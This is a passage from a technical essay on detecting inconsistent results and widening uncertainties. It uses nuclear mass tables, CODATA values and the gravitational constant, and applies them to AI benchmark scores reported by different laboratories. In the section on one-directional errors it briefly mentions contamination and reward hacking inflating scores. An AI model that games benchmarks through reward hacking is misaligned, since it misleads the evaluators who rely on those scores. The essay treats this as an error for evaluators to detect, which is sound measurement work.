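and should be $1 \pm 1/\sqrt{2(Q-M)}$. In the example it is 1.22, where 1 ± 0.71 is expected. A single degree of freedom makes for a weak test, but AME2020 has 897 of them, which narrows the expected range to 1 ± 0.024.

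Huang and colleagues describe the normalized deviations as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation should be smaller than that, because each datum pulls the adjusted value toward itself. If a datum has significance $s$, its normalized deviation has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-s}$. A secondary datum has a significance of 1, so its deviation is always zero. Over all the primary data in AME2020, $v^2$ should average $897/2201 \approx 0.41$, which makes a typical deviation about 0.64.

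The partial consistency factor allows for this. For a group of $p$ data, usually from one laboratory and method, it is

$$\chi_n^p = \sqrt{\frac{Q}{Q-M}\cdot\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} v_i^2}.$$

The partial factor should also be about 1, but with a wider spread, since $p$ data have only about $p(Q-M)/Q$ degrees of freedom. Ten primary data in AME2020 have about four, so their partial factor should be 1 ± 0.35, and a value of 1.3 would be very weak evidence that the data conflict.

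### One loop and two

If the measurement of $y$ were 31 ± 2 instead of 25 ± 2, the loop from the reference to $x$, on to $y$ and back would give $10 + 12 - 31 = -9$ keV instead of zero, with an uncertainty of $\sqrt{1+1+4} \approx 2.45$ keV. The consistency factor would be $9/2.45 \approx 3.7$, and chance would produce a value at least this large about once in 4,000 cases.

The loop shows that the data conflict but not which datum is wrong, since changing $x$ to 19, $y$ to 22 or the difference to 21 would close it equally well. The adjusted values are $x = 11.5$, $y = 25$ and $y - x = 13.5$, so the normalized deviations are 1.5, −3 and 1.5. The deviation of $y$ is the largest because $y$ is the least precise datum and the adjustment moves it most, so its size does not show that $y$ is wrong. Dividing each deviation by its expected spread, $\sqrt{1-s}$, gives a magnitude of 3.7 for all three.

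A second loop can show which datum is at fault. Suppose somebody measures another nuclide, $z = 17 \pm 1$, and the difference $y - z = 5 \pm 1$. The route through $z$ also gives $y = 22$, so this loop also fails to close by 9 keV. But a loop that goes out through $x$ and back through $z$, without using the direct measurement of $y$, gives $10 + 12 - 5 - 17 = 0 \pm 2$. The direct measurement, $y = 31$, is the only datum that is in both of the loops that fail and not in the one that closes. In a new adjustment, its deviation is 4.0 times the expected spread, compared with 1.6 times for each of the other four data.

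If $z$ had been 26, the route through $z$ would have confirmed the 31. The 10 or the 12 would then have been suspect, and deciding between them would have required another loop.

Physicists found a loop of this kind among the lightest nuclei. Rau, Heiße and colleagues (2022), in *Penning-trap mass measurements of the deuteron and the HD+ molecular ion*, added the masses of the proton and the deuteron (the nucleus of heavy hydrogen) and subtracted that of the helium-3 nucleus. Measurements of the three particles against carbon-12 gave one value, and a direct comparison of helium-3 with HD+, a molecular ion made of a proton, a deuteron and an electron, gave another. The values differed by 484 ± 97 trillionths of an atomic mass unit, or 5 standard deviations.

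The group then measured the deuteron and HD+ against carbon-12, which created another loop, because the mass of the ion has to equal the masses of its parts less their binding energy. With the group's own proton and deuteron masses, the loop closed to within 15 ± 71 trillionths of a u. With older values from the University of Washington, it missed by 517 ± 158. This suggested that the Washington data were wrong, although an error common to all the group's measurements could have gone unnoticed. *Penning-Trap Mass Measurement of Helium-4* (Sasidharan, Bezrodnova and colleagues, 2023) reports that the group's masses also agree with ratios measured at Florida State University and with laser spectroscopy of HD+, which makes such an error less likely.

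### How consistent the mass tables are

AME2020's chi-square is 938, against an expected 897 ± 42, and its consistency factor is 1.023. Taken literally, that factor means the input uncertainties are about 2% too small on average, but chance could easily explain the difference. The 2012 and 2016 editions fitted slightly better, but the editions from 1983 to 2003 fitted less well, according to figures given by Audi.

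| Edition | Degrees of freedom | Expected factor | Actual factor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1983 | 760 | 1 ± 0.026 | 1.062 |
| 1993 | 635 | 1 ± 0.028 | 1.176 |
| 1995 | 622 | 1 ± 0.028 | 1.169 |
| 2003 | 534 | 1 ± 0.031 | 1.235 |
| 2012 | 771 | 1 ± 0.025 | 0.996 |
| 2016 | 816 | 1 ± 0.025 | 1.005 |
| 2020 | 897 | 1 ± 0.024 | 1.023 |

Audi's reading of the 2003 result was that experimenters had on average been too optimistic about their errors by 23%, which he considered acceptable.

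For AME2020, Huang and colleagues also calculated partial factors for 185 groups of data. Of these, 98 were above 1 and 2 were above 2. Chance alone should put between a third and a half of the factors above 1, depending on the size of the groups, so 98, or 53%, is slightly more than expected. But the previous edition gives the same counts, so the evaluators may not have recalculated them.

### Agreement after selection

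A factor near 1 is weaker evidence than it would be if the evaluators had put all the data into the adjustment unchanged. They check every significant datum that differs from its adjusted value by more than 2 standard deviations, and sometimes 1.5. They correct some of these data, reject others and widen the uncertainties of certain groups. AME2020 leaves out 951 measurements that the evaluators did not accept. Audi acknowledges that groups with high partial factors are extremely rare because deviating data are "cured before entering the 'machinery'" of the adjustment.

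If evaluators deleted every result more than 2 stated standard deviations from the true value, data with correct uncertainties would have a factor of 0.88, and a factor of 1 would mean that the real errors were about 38% larger than stated. AME's evaluators don't follow such a crude rule, and they reject many results for reasons unrelated to disagreement. Their uncertainties are therefore probably not that far off, but the factor of 1.023 alone can't establish that.

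The repeated measurements in AME2020 also suggest some selection. The evaluators averaged them before the adjustment, so disagreements within an average do not count toward the 938. If the stated uncertainties were right, at least 32% of the averages should have a consistency factor above 1, but only 21.8% do. Measurements of the same quantity therefore agree better than their stated uncertainties predict. Either the experimenters overstated some of their uncertainties, or results that disagreed were already missing from the data.

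The same caution applies to other reference values. In *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*, Mohr, Taylor and Newell (2012) report a factor of 0.88 for an adjustment of 160 data with 83 unknowns. They reached it after doubling the uncertainties of two conflicting results relevant to the Planck constant. They also left out measurements on muonic hydrogen, in which a heavier particle, the muon, replaces the electron, because these were too inconsistent with the other data.

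Still, mass evaluators published a factor of 1.235 in 2003, so they clearly don't keep rejecting data until the factor reaches 1. A factor that stays high after selection is good evidence of a problem, though a factor near 1 is much weaker evidence that there is none.

Huang and colleagues concede that their choices are "unavoidably subjective" and defend them by pointing to later measurements. These are a better test because nobody could have selected the earlier data to agree with them. In *Benchmarking nuclear energy density functionals with new mass data*, Qu, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 296 masses published between 2021 and 2024. AME2020 already had experimental values for 241 of them, and for 73 of those the old and new error bars do not overlap.

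Many of these mismatches are expected even if the uncertainties are correct, because the error bars show only one standard deviation. If one of the two uncertainties is much larger than the other, correct error bars fail to overlap 32% of the time, or in about 76 of 241 cases. If the two are equal, they fail to overlap 16% of the time, or in about 38 cases. New measurements are often far more precise than old ones, so 73 mismatches is plausible for a table with roughly correct uncertainties, though it is near the top of the range.

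Counting overlaps also ignores how large the disagreements are. For iron-67, the error bars are 295 keV apart. A consistency factor calculated from the 241 differences would be a better test. It would still not be a random check of the table, because experimenters tend to remeasure masses that are poorly known or that they already doubt.

The accuracy of the table's individual masses varies. *High-precision mass measurement of doubly magic 208Pb* found in 2022 that AME2020's mass for lead-208 was within 1.2 standard deviations of a value almost a hundred times more precise. The discrepancy was larger for cadmium-119, at 2.1 standard deviations according to *High-precision Penning-trap mass measurements of Cd and In isotopes at JYFLTRAP* (2023), and for helium-4, at 3.2 according to Sasidharan and colleagues. The cadmium mass had rested on a single experiment and the helium mass on a single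 laboratory, so the network had little or nothing to check them against.

### Errors that no internal test can find

Some errors leave every normalized deviation unchanged. Let $K$ be the matrix of coefficients, and suppose the errors in the data equal $Kc$ for some vector $c$. The adjusted masses are then wrong by exactly $c$, but they fit the faulty data as well as the correct masses would fit error-free data. No statistic calculated from the deviations can detect such errors, however many data there are.

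A common calibration can have this effect. If every energy in a loop is too large by the same factor, the loop still closes, because $1.01 \times (10 + 12 - 22)$ is also zero. Huang and colleagues recount that in 1986 Taylor and Cohen found that the ratio of the volt maintained by national laboratories to the international volt had changed by as much as 7 parts per million. For the 2,224.6 keV released when hydrogen captures a neutron, this would amount to 0.016 keV, about 35 times the present uncertainty. Loops made up only of energies measured against the same volt could not have revealed the change, but a comparison with frequency ratios from a Penning trap could have, because those ratios don't depend on the volt.

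A method can also have an error that every laboratory using it repeats. *Reinvestigation of 91Sr and 95Y atomic masses using the JYFLTRAP Penning trap* (2023) discusses two nuclides for which several beta-decay measurements agreed with each other but differed from earlier Penning-trap values, by 3.0 standard deviations for strontium-91 and 1.8 for yttrium-95. The beta-decay results could all share an error, so their agreement does little to show which values are right.

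With benchmark scores, an error that affects a model equally in every harness doesn't change the deviations, because the fit adds it to the model's level $a_m$. The same is true of an error that affects every model equally in one harness, which the fit adds to the harness's offset $b_h$.

Contamination is an example. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions but has also memorized the answers to a fifth of them, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. It will score $0.8 \times 60 + 20 = 68$. Every laboratory that uses these questions will get about 68, so their results will agree closely even though they are all about 8 points too high.

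A faulty answer key has the same effect. If the key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a model that really gets 90% right will score about 85.5% at every laboratory. If the laboratories all use the same AI judge, and it favors long answers, they will all score wordy models too high.

To expose such errors, somebody has to change something the laboratories share, by writing new questions, checking the key independently or using a different grader. The evaluator can treat the new version as another harness with its own offset. If the contaminated model drops by 8 points on new questions and other models don't drop, no single offset will fit, and chi-square will rise. But a small test could easily miss a drop of that size. With two different sets of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the difference between single-run scores of 68% and 60% has a standard error of about 4.8 points.

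Known shared errors cause a different problem. If each laboratory's $\sigma_i$ includes them, the data look too consistent, as they probably did in Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond. The evaluator can avoid this by calculating chi-square with the full covariance matrix $V$ of the data, as Margolis and Gill do for atomic clocks:

$$\chi^2 = (q-\bar q)^T V^{-1}(q-\bar q).$$

This accounts for shared errors that somebody has already recognized and estimated. It does not help to find new ones.

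### A partial factor for each developer

For benchmarks, a group could be all the scores that one developer obtained with one harness. The evaluator would fit the model levels and harness offsets to everyone's scores, then calculate the partial factor from the group's normalized deviations.

The MMLU scores that Hugging Face published in 2023 provide a trial of the method. They cover eight models in three versions of the evaluation code, which gives 24 scores. With one version as the reference, the fit has eight model levels and two version offsets, leaving 14 degrees of freedom. The scores came without uncertainties, so this calculation assumes 1 point for each. Assuming half a point instead would double every consistency factor.

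| Data in the fit | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All three versions | 4.1 | 3.7 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Without EleutherAI | 0.8 | 0.8 | – | 0.8 |

The test correctly shows that constant offsets do not describe these data and that EleutherAI's version is inconsistent with the other two. Those two also have high factors, but only because they are fitted together with EleutherAI's scores. Without EleutherAI's scores, they agree well.

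EleutherAI's code stands out because the other two versions gave similar results, which does not mean it was wrong. If two groups had compared complete answers, as EleutherAI did, the original code would have had the highest factor. With only two versions, the fit would have split the disagreement evenly and given both the same factor. A partial factor can therefore single out one party only if at least three have tested the same models.

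AME's formula also needs a change for small networks. It corrects every group by the average factor $Q/(Q-M)$, although some data influence their own adjusted values more than others. In the loop with $y = 31 \pm 2$, it would give $y$ a partial factor of 5.2 and the other two data 2.6 each, even though all three are equally suspect. Dividing by the group's own expected sum of squares avoids this:

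$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum v_i^2}{\sum (1-s_i)}}.$$

All three data then get 3.7. The correction makes no difference to the MMLU example, where every score has the same significance.

The number of models a developer has to share with others depends on how large an error the evaluator wants to detect. The table assumes that other laboratories have already measured the models' levels very precisely, so only the developer's own errors matter. Its last column gives the chance of noticing that the developer's errors are twice as large as stated.

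| Shared models | Factor exceeded by chance 5% of the time | Chance of detecting doubled errors |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.96 | 33% |
| 3 | 1.73 | 47% |
| 5 | 1.54 | 67% |
| 9 | 1.39 | 87% |
| 11 | 1.35 | 92% |

The calculation needs only two shared models, but a reasonably reliable test needs about nine. Even with enough models, an evaluator who tests 20 honest developers at the 5% level should expect one false alarm.

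A high factor would mean that a developer's scores scatter around the fit by more than the stated uncertainties allow. The developer may have ignored run-to-run randomness, given some models a larger budget or made a mistake. Suppose a developer's harness scores the developer's own models 9 points higher than the reference harness does, but competitors' models only 3 points higher. The developer may have put less effort into running the competitors' models, or it may have trained its own models to work well in that harness. The factor would be the same in both cases, so the evaluator would have to look at the prompts, budgets and transcripts to tell them apart.

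A developer that tests only its own models could exaggerate all their scores equally and still have a low partial factor. If it added 5 points to every score, its offset would rise by 5 and its partial factor would stay the same. To catch this, someone else would have to run the developer's harness and compare the scores.

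## Widening uncertainties when results disagree

A consistency test can show that two results conflict without showing which is wrong. If the evaluators find nothing to correct and no good reason to reject either result, they can still publish an average, but it needs a larger uncertainty than the usual formula gives. They can widen the uncertainty in several ways, which can give quite different answers.

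### Multiplying by the consistency factor

Suppose two laboratories run a model in the same harness and report scores of 70 ± 1 and 80 ± 3. The weights are 1 and 1/9, so the mean and its uncertainty are

$$\frac{1 \times 70 + \tfrac{1}{9} \times 80}{10/9} = 71.0, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{10/9}} = 0.95.$$

The 0.95 is the internal uncertainty, which depends only on the stated errors. Chi-square is $1^2 + (9/3)^2 = 10$ with one degree of freedom, so the consistency factor is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. The physicist Raymond Birge suggested in 1932 that evaluators multiply the internal uncertainty by this factor. This gives an external uncertainty of $0.95 \times 3.16 = 3.0$, so the average becomes 71.0 ± 3.0.

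Birge's rule assumes that both laboratories understated their errors by the same factor, so the scores should have been reported as 70 ± 3.2 and 80 ± 9.5. The ratio of the weights stays the same, so the mean does too. If two conflicting results have equal stated errors, the external uncertainty is half the gap between them. For example, 70 ± 1 and 80 ± 1 give 75 ± 5, and so do 70 ± 2 and 80 ± 2.

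The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024), the standard reference on the properties of particles, widens the uncertainty of an average when the factor is above 1. The group doesn't know which experiments understated their errors, so it assumes they all did. It calculates the factor only from the more precise experiments, because the others barely affect the mean but can mask a conflict among the precise ones. If the disagreement is very large, the group may make an educated guess at the uncertainty or publish no average, but it doesn't say exactly how large the disagreement must be. The low threshold still seems to apply in the 2026 edition, since Takahashi (2026), in *Tests of Discrete Space-Time Symmetries*, lists factors from 1.1 to 3.0.

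AME applies Birge's rule to repeated measurements only if the factor exceeds 2.5. Huang and colleagues explain that a system as large as theirs will contain many factors above 1 or 2 anyway, and that widening the uncertainty in all those cases would invalidate the chi-square test of the whole adjustment. For two results with correct uncertainties, the factor exceeds 1 by chance in 32% of cases, 2 in 4.6% and 2.5 in 1.2%. With a threshold of 1, the evaluators would unnecessarily widen the uncertainties of nearly a third of such averages, and they would never narrow the uncertainties where results happened to agree too well. The expected contribution of these averages to chi-square would fall by about 15%, which could hide a real problem elsewhere. This concern doesn't apply to someone averaging a single quantity, because the average isn't part of a larger adjustment that has to be tested.

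The evaluators seem never to have applied the rule in AME2020. The largest factor in their list of the worst averages is 2.44, for a neutron capture on tungsten-186 and for the beta decay of cerium-144. The list probably omits no larger factor, since it contains 16 factors above 2 and the evaluators report that 1.3% of 1,189 averages exceed that value. In the 1993 edition, however, the rule affected 1.5% of 929 averages, or about 14, according to Audi. In three other cases the stated errors differed so much that the evaluators no longer trusted them, so they took a plain average and used the scatter of the values as its uncertainty.

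AME's evaluators now evidently deal with most conflicts before this stage. Six of the worst averages in AME2016 are missing from the AME2020 list, three because of new measurements and three because the evaluators added uncertainty for ambiguous alpha decays. Anyone who copied only the 2.5 rule from AME would miss the steps that handle most conflicts.

### Laboratory factors

AME more often widens the uncertainties of a whole group of data. If the mass-spectrometry results of one laboratory have a high partial consistency factor, the evaluators multiply the uncertainties of all those results by 1.5, 2.5 or 4.0 before the adjustment. This divides the weights by 2.25, 6.25 or 16, so, unlike Birge's rule, it can change the adjusted masses.

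Huang and colleagues give the example of a group labelled H25, which has a factor of 2.5. One of its results is a mass difference involving gadolinium-155 and europium-153, with a stated uncertainty of 2.4 millionths of a u. The evaluators multiply this by the factor to get 6.0. All the other data together determine the same difference to within 0.79, so the measurement has only 1/58 of their combined weight. AME leaves out data with less than about a tenth of the weight of the rest, so it excludes this measurement. With its original uncertainty, the measurement would have had about 1/9 of the weight of the rest, just enough to stay in.

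If the laboratory that reported 70 ± 1 had a factor of 2.5, its score would enter the average as 70 ± 2.5, and the mean would rise from 71.0 to 74.1 ± 1.9. With a factor of 4.0, the mean would be 76.4 ± 2.4, closer to the other laboratory's score. The evaluator would need good evidence for such a large correction, and it has to come from the laboratory's record on other models, because either laboratory could be wrong about this one. A reasonably reliable test takes about nine models that other laboratories have also scored, and few developers have that many. AME's coarse steps also make sense, because a partial factor based on a handful of data is too uncertain to justify a correction as precise as 1.83.

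### Adding a between-laboratory variance

Medical researchers usually treat conflicting studies differently. They assume that each one has an additional error of its own, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. For scores, $\tau^2$ is the between-laboratory variance, and the evaluator adds it to the squared uncertainty of every result. The most common way to estimate it is the method of Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird. For $n$ results with weights $w_i$,

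$$\tau^2 = \frac{\chi^2 - (n-1)}{\sum w_i - \sum w_i^2 / \sum w_i},$$

or zero if this is negative. For 70 ± 1 and 80 ± 3, the sum of the weights is 1.111 and the sum of their squares is 1.012, so

$$\tau^2 = \frac{10-1}{1.111 - 1.012/1.111} = \frac{9}{0.2} = 45.$$

The variances become $1 + 45 = 46$ and $9 + 45 = 54$. With the new weights, the mean and its uncertainty are

$$\frac{70/46 + 80/54}{1/46 + 1/54} = 74.6, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/46 + 1/54}} = 5.0.$$

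Birge's rule and DerSimonian and Laird's method give means 3.6 points apart because they distribute the missing variance differently. According to the stated errors, the difference between the scores has a variance of $1 + 9 = 10$. The actual difference is 10 points, or 100 when squared, so both methods raise the variance to 100. Birge's rule multiplies both laboratories' variances by ten, to 10 and 90, and the first score keeps 90% of the weight. DerSimonian and Laird's method adds 45 to each laboratory's variance, which reduces the first score's weight to 54%.

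| Treatment | First score | Second score | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As stated | 70 ± 1.0 | 80 ± 3.0 | 71.0 ± 0.95 |
| Birge's rule | 70 ± 3.2 | 80 ± 9.5 | 71.0 ± 3.0 |
| Laboratory factor of 2.5 on the first | 70 ± 2.5 | 80 ± 3.0 | 74.1 ± 1.9 |
| Between-laboratory variance | 70 ± 6.8 | 80 ± 7.3 | 74.6 ± 5.0 |

For benchmarks, adding a common uncertainty is usually more plausible than multiplying by a common factor. One laboratory might run GPQA Diamond 64 times and another only once, which gives run-to-run uncertainties of about 0.26 and 2.1 points. If their scores conflict, the cause is probably a difference in setup, such as the prompt or the time limit, and more runs would not reduce that error. Birge's rule would still give the first laboratory 64 times the weight of the second. With an added standard deviation of 3 points, the ratio falls to 1.5. Trassinelli and Maxton (2024),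 in *A minimalistic and general weighted averaging method for inconsistent data*, similarly consider a single common factor poorly suited to averages over several laboratories, whose systematic errors may be unrelated.

However, an added variance can give more weight to poor results as well as good ones. If the laboratory that reported 80 ± 3 ran a small test carelessly, the method has moved the mean 3.6 points in the wrong direction.

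### The gravitational constant

The strength of gravity, $G$, is a good test of these methods because physicists have measured it many times and still disagree. Merkatas, Toman and colleagues examine 16 results in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant of Gravitation* (2019). The results have a chi-square of 198 with 15 degrees of freedom, which gives a consistency factor of 3.6. Merkatas and colleagues call the uncertainty missing from the stated errors "dark uncertainty" because it becomes visible only when someone compares independent results.

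| Method | $G$ in $10^{-11}\ \mathrm{m^3\,kg^{-1}\,s^{-2}}$ |
|---|---:|
| One common multiplier | 6.67429 ± 0.00013 |
| One added variance (DerSimonian-Laird) | 6.67399 ± 0.00025 |
| Different added variances for different results | 6.67408 ± 0.00024 |

The values from the first two methods are 0.00030 apart, more than twice the uncertainty of the first, so the choice of method matters even with 16 careful measurements. Merkatas and colleagues object that multiplication leaves four of the less precise results with practically no influence, while a single added variance widens the uncertainties of results near the consensus as well as those far from it, by the same variance. They prefer the last method, which assigns the results to clusters probabilistically and estimates a separate dark uncertainty for each cluster.

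The multiplier is also poorly known. Its most likely value is 3.5, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 4.6, so the widened uncertainty is about twice as large at the top of the interval as at the bottom.

CODATA, the committee that recommends values for the physical constants, has sometimes gone well beyond Birge's rule. In 1998 it had a very precise measurement of $G$ that was far from all the others. Trassinelli and Maxton describe how the committee left this result out of the average but multiplied the uncertainty of the remaining ones by 37, so that the outlier was only four standard uncertainties away. The recommended value, 6.673 ± 0.010, was very imprecise because nobody could yet prove the outlier wrong. Physicists later found a large systematic error in the outlier, and CODATA's 2014 value, 6.67408, differs from the 1998 value by only about a tenth of the widened uncertainty.

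### With only two or three laboratories

Most benchmark conflicts involve only two or three laboratories, which makes the consistency factor a very unreliable guide. If two laboratories have both understated their errors by half, their consistency factor will still be below 1 in 38% of cases, and the evaluator will see no reason to widen the uncertainties.

A Bayesian calculation can take this into account. It treats the common multiplier as unknown and averages over all its possible values. Trassinelli and Maxton give the result as Birge's factor multiplied by

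$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n-3}}.$$

This adds 7% for 16 results, 41% for five and 73% for four. For three results it requires dividing by zero, and for two the number under the root is negative. This happens because the average follows a Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. With two or fewer degrees of freedom, the tails are so heavy that the distribution has no finite standard deviation.

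The distribution still has a 95% interval, which for 70 ± 1 and 80 ± 3 is 33% to 109%. This is absurd for a benchmark score, partly because the calculation estimates the size of the errors only from the gap between the two scores. An evaluator usually knows more, such as the number of questions and runs and how far laboratories tend to differ on similar tests.

Pooling the conflicts across models would help. If two laboratories have both scored the same ten models, an evaluator can estimate one between-laboratory variance from all ten differences, much as AME evaluators judge a laboratory by its whole record. This works for errors that vary from model to model, but a shift that affects all ten models equally counts as only one observation.

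### How often stated errors are too small

The consistency factors of the mass tables suggest that physicists understate their errors only modestly on average. Audi traces the 23% shortfall in the 2003 edition to both main types of data, with a factor of 1.27 for reaction and decay energies and 1.16 for mass spectrometry. Of the groups of data from single laboratories, 57% had a partial factor above 1, compared with the 33% he expected, and 5.5% had one above 2. These data had already passed the evaluators' selection, so errors in the original publications were probably understated by more.

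The stated uncertainties in measurements of $G$ were much too small, and in some cases the reason is known. A group in Wuhan published 6.6699 ± 0.0007 in 1999. It had not corrected for the gravity of the air that its heavy test masses displaced, or for their uneven density. The corrected value, 6.6723 ± 0.0009, was 3.4 of the original standard uncertainties higher. Another group published 6.67234 ± 0.00014 in 2010. In 2018 it reported that it had miscalculated two effects. The corrections partly canceled but still moved the value by almost two of the original uncertainties.

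Some experimenters avoid overconfidence. In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the density of the Earth, from which one can calculate $G$. He judged the uncertainty by the full scatter of his 23 best measurements, about 3.5%, although the usual formula for the uncertainty of an average would have given a value almost five times smaller. Merkatas and colleagues calculate that his result implies a value of $G$ only 0.34% from the modern one.

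The Particle Data Group suggests that fields differ because statistical errors, which are easier to estimate, are often at least as large as systematic ones in particle physics, whereas systematic errors dominate most measurements of the fundamental constants. By that reasoning, the stated errors should be fairly accurate for a multiple-choice test in a fixed harness and much too small for an agent benchmark, where time limits and tools strongly affect scores. The limited evidence from benchmarks fits this. Developers' GPQA Diamond scores agreed with Epoch AI's even more closely than the errors predicted, while Messing found the usual standard errors far too small in two applications with AI judges. Nobody seems to have surveyed benchmark scores as broadly as the mass evaluators survey their data.

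### Errors that push in one direction

Birge's rule and the between-laboratory variance both treat the unknown errors as equally likely to be positive or negative, which is often wrong for benchmarks. Weak elicitation can only lower a score relative to the model's best performance, while contamination and reward hacking normally raise it. If one laboratory reports 70 because its harness cut the model off and another reports 80 because the model had seen some of the answers, the interval 71.0 ± 3.0 does not account for either problem. If both laboratories used weak harnesses, the model's best performance may be above both scores.

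The objection depends partly on what the score is meant to measure. A reference harness measures performance under fixed settings, which may include a low budget, so weak elicitation is an error only for someone who wants to know the model's best performance. Contamination and reward hacking distort the score whether the aim is to measure performance under those settings or at its best.

Mass evaluators have a way to handle a lopsided error if they know its size. Some experimenters report a result as $X^{+a}_{-b}$, with different uncertainties above and below. Audi replaces it with a symmetric result centered on

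$$X + 0.64(a-b), \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sigma^2 = \left(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\right)(a-b)^2 + ab.$$

Suppose an evaluator thinks that weak elicitation could easily have lowered the score of the first laboratory's model by 10 points, and writes that score as $70^{+10}_{-1}$. This becomes 75.8 ± 6.3, so the correction raises the score as well as widening its uncertainty. The second score becomes 84.5 ± 6.9 if the evaluator suspects weak elicitation there too, or 75.5 ± 6.9 if the evaluator instead suspects contamination that raised it by as much.

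| Suspected error in the 70 | Suspected error in the 80 | Mean |
|---|---|---:|
| Weak elicitation | Weak elicitation | 79.7 ± 4.6 |
| Weak elicitation | Contamination | 75.7 ± 4.6 |
| None | Contamination | 70.1 ± 1.0 |

Chi-square is below 1 in all three cases, so the scores fit each explanation, and the evaluator has to look at transcripts, budgets and fresh questions to choose between them. The 10 points are also invented. For a real benchmark, someone would have to measure how much a better harness or a new set of questions changes the score.

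Defenders of widening can reply that a wide interval is still better than a narrow one, because it is a warning that something is wrong. The Particle Data Group makes this argument for its own method. It regards the size of the factor as the warning, and readers can look up the data and average a different selection. This works only if the evaluator publishes the factor along with the average. A reader who sees only 71.0 ± 3.0 can't tell whether the interval is wide because two laboratories disagree or because the score comes from a single small test.

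The interval must also be wide enough to show that the results disagree. The second laboratory's score of 80 is three standard uncertainties from Birge's 71.0 ± 3.0, so a reader would conclude that 80 is practically impossible, although that score is half of the evidence. The between-laboratory variance works better here because it gives 74.6 ± 5.0, which places 80 only about one standard uncertainty away.

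When results fall into separate groups, even a wide interval is misleading. Physicists measure the lifetime of the free neutron with trapped, very slow neutrons or with a beam, and the two methods have long disagreed. Navas (2025), the Particle Data Group's listing for the neutron, averages eight results from slow neutrons. Adding the one beam measurement of similar precision would give 878.6 ± 0.6 seconds, with a scale factor of 2.2. Published measurements of the proton's radius form two peaks, and Trassinelli and Maxton consider any weighted average of them inappropriate and recommend using the whole probability distribution instead. The equivalent for two benchmark scores that conflict as badly as 70 ± 1 and 80 ± 3 would be to publish both, with their harnesses, until somebody finds out why they differ.

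## Duplicates, rejected results and the evaluator's judgement

Mass evaluators decide which results to use before they average them or widen uncertainties. Of the 13,812 experimental data in AME2020, only 5,841 enter the calculation. The other 7,971 still appear in the published list, each with a letter showing why it was left out. The table shows how Huang and colleagues use the letters and what each could mean for a benchmark score.

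| Label | Number of data | Reason for leaving the result out | Possible benchmark equivalent |
|---|---:|---|---|
| U | 6,023 | It has less than about a tenth of the weight of the other data on the same quantity | A single run beside an average of many |
| O | 997 | The same group has published a newer result | A developer's earlier score in the same setup |
| B | 533 | It conflicts with a result that seems more reliable | A score that conflicts with a better documented one |
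| C | 161 | As for B, but it did not appear in a refereed journal | The same, but from an informal post |
| D | 81 | It is far from the trend of neighboring masses | A score far from the trend of earlier models |
| F | 176 | The evaluators or the experimenters seriously doubt the experiment | A run with a broken tool or leaked answers |

### Weak, superseded and rejected results

Applying the label U takes little judgement. Leaving out a result with a tenth of the combined weight of the others raises the uncertainty of the average by less than 5%. Since 2012 the evaluators have tried to print even these results, because an old measurement can help to settle a conflict between new ones.

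For a benchmark, the label would depend on which errors the uncertainty includes. Suppose one GPQA Diamond score comes from a single run and another is the average of 16 runs. If the uncertainty includes only run-to-run randomness, the single run has a sixteenth of the average's weight and would get a U. If differences in setup add 3 points to the uncertainty of each score, the single run has about 70% of the average's weight and has to stay.

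When a group has measured the same quantity twice by the same method and published both results in refereed journals, AME usually uses only the latest and labels the earlier one O. Huang and colleagues argue that a group that considered both results equally good would have averaged them in its latest paper. They also don't want averaging to shrink systematic errors that the two results may share. If the newer result appeared only in a preprint, thesis or conference talk, they keep the older one, unless the newer one updates it. They use all of a group's independent results if the papers discuss the systematic errors explicitly.

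This rule applies to METR's two time horizons for GPT-5.4, so only the corrected one should count. But a developer that retests an old model with a better harness has changed the method, so the new score does not replace the old one. The rule is also easier to abuse with benchmarks, because rerunning one is inexpensive and no referees review launch tables. A developer could repeat a test until it got a result it liked, then publish that as its latest score. An evaluator would have to ask how many times the developer ran the test and why the developer repeated it.

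The 951 results labelled B, C, D or F depend most on judgement. They make up 14% of the data left after the weak and superseded results are removed. According to Audi, evaluators make such decisions by checking the calibration and stated precision, looking at the shape of the peaks in the published spectra, and searching for the quantity that the experimenters actually measured. They then compare the result with earlier ones and often write to the experimenters. If they find a specific mistake, they correct it. If they have serious doubts but find no specific mistake, they label the result F and explain why in a comment. A result labelled F can still be close to the adjusted value, since a flawed experiment may give the right answer by luck.

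The evaluators also reject a mass if the same experiment gave a half-life that strongly contradicts a well-established one. A benchmark evaluator could use a similar check. If a laboratory's score for a widely tested model is far from everyone else's, its scores for other models from the same series of runs are doubtful too.

Sometimes two results conflict and neither paper reveals a mistake. The evaluators then choose the one that seems more reliable "based on past experience", or the one that fits better with neighboring masses. Huang and colleagues defend this subjective recipe by saying that their estimates have agreed with most new measurements. That defense closely follows a sentence Audi wrote years earlier about the uncertainties of extrapolated masses, so it supports the evaluators' use of trends better than it supports their choices between conflicting experiments.

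### Measurements replaced by a trend

The masses of all nuclides, plotted against their numbers of protons and neutrons, form four nearly parallel sheets. There are four because protons pair up with protons and neutrons with neutrons, so the mass depends on whether each number is odd or even. Each sheet is smooth except where the structure of the nucleus changes, for example where protons or neutrons fill a shell.

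The evaluators look for irregularities in differences between nuclides on the same sheet, such as the energy needed to remove two neutrons. An interactive program shows them four graphs at once, and they can move a doubtful mass until all four look smooth. They set the uncertainty by guessing how far the mass could move before the graphs looked too distorted.

The evaluators replace a measured value in this way only if the mass depends on a single relation that no different method has checked. Nuclides with the same number of protons or neutrons must also show no similar deviation. Audi regards a deviation shared by a whole region as a possible sign of new physics, and a lone one as a reason to doubt the measurement. The number of replaced values rose from 33 in AME2016 to 77 in AME2020.

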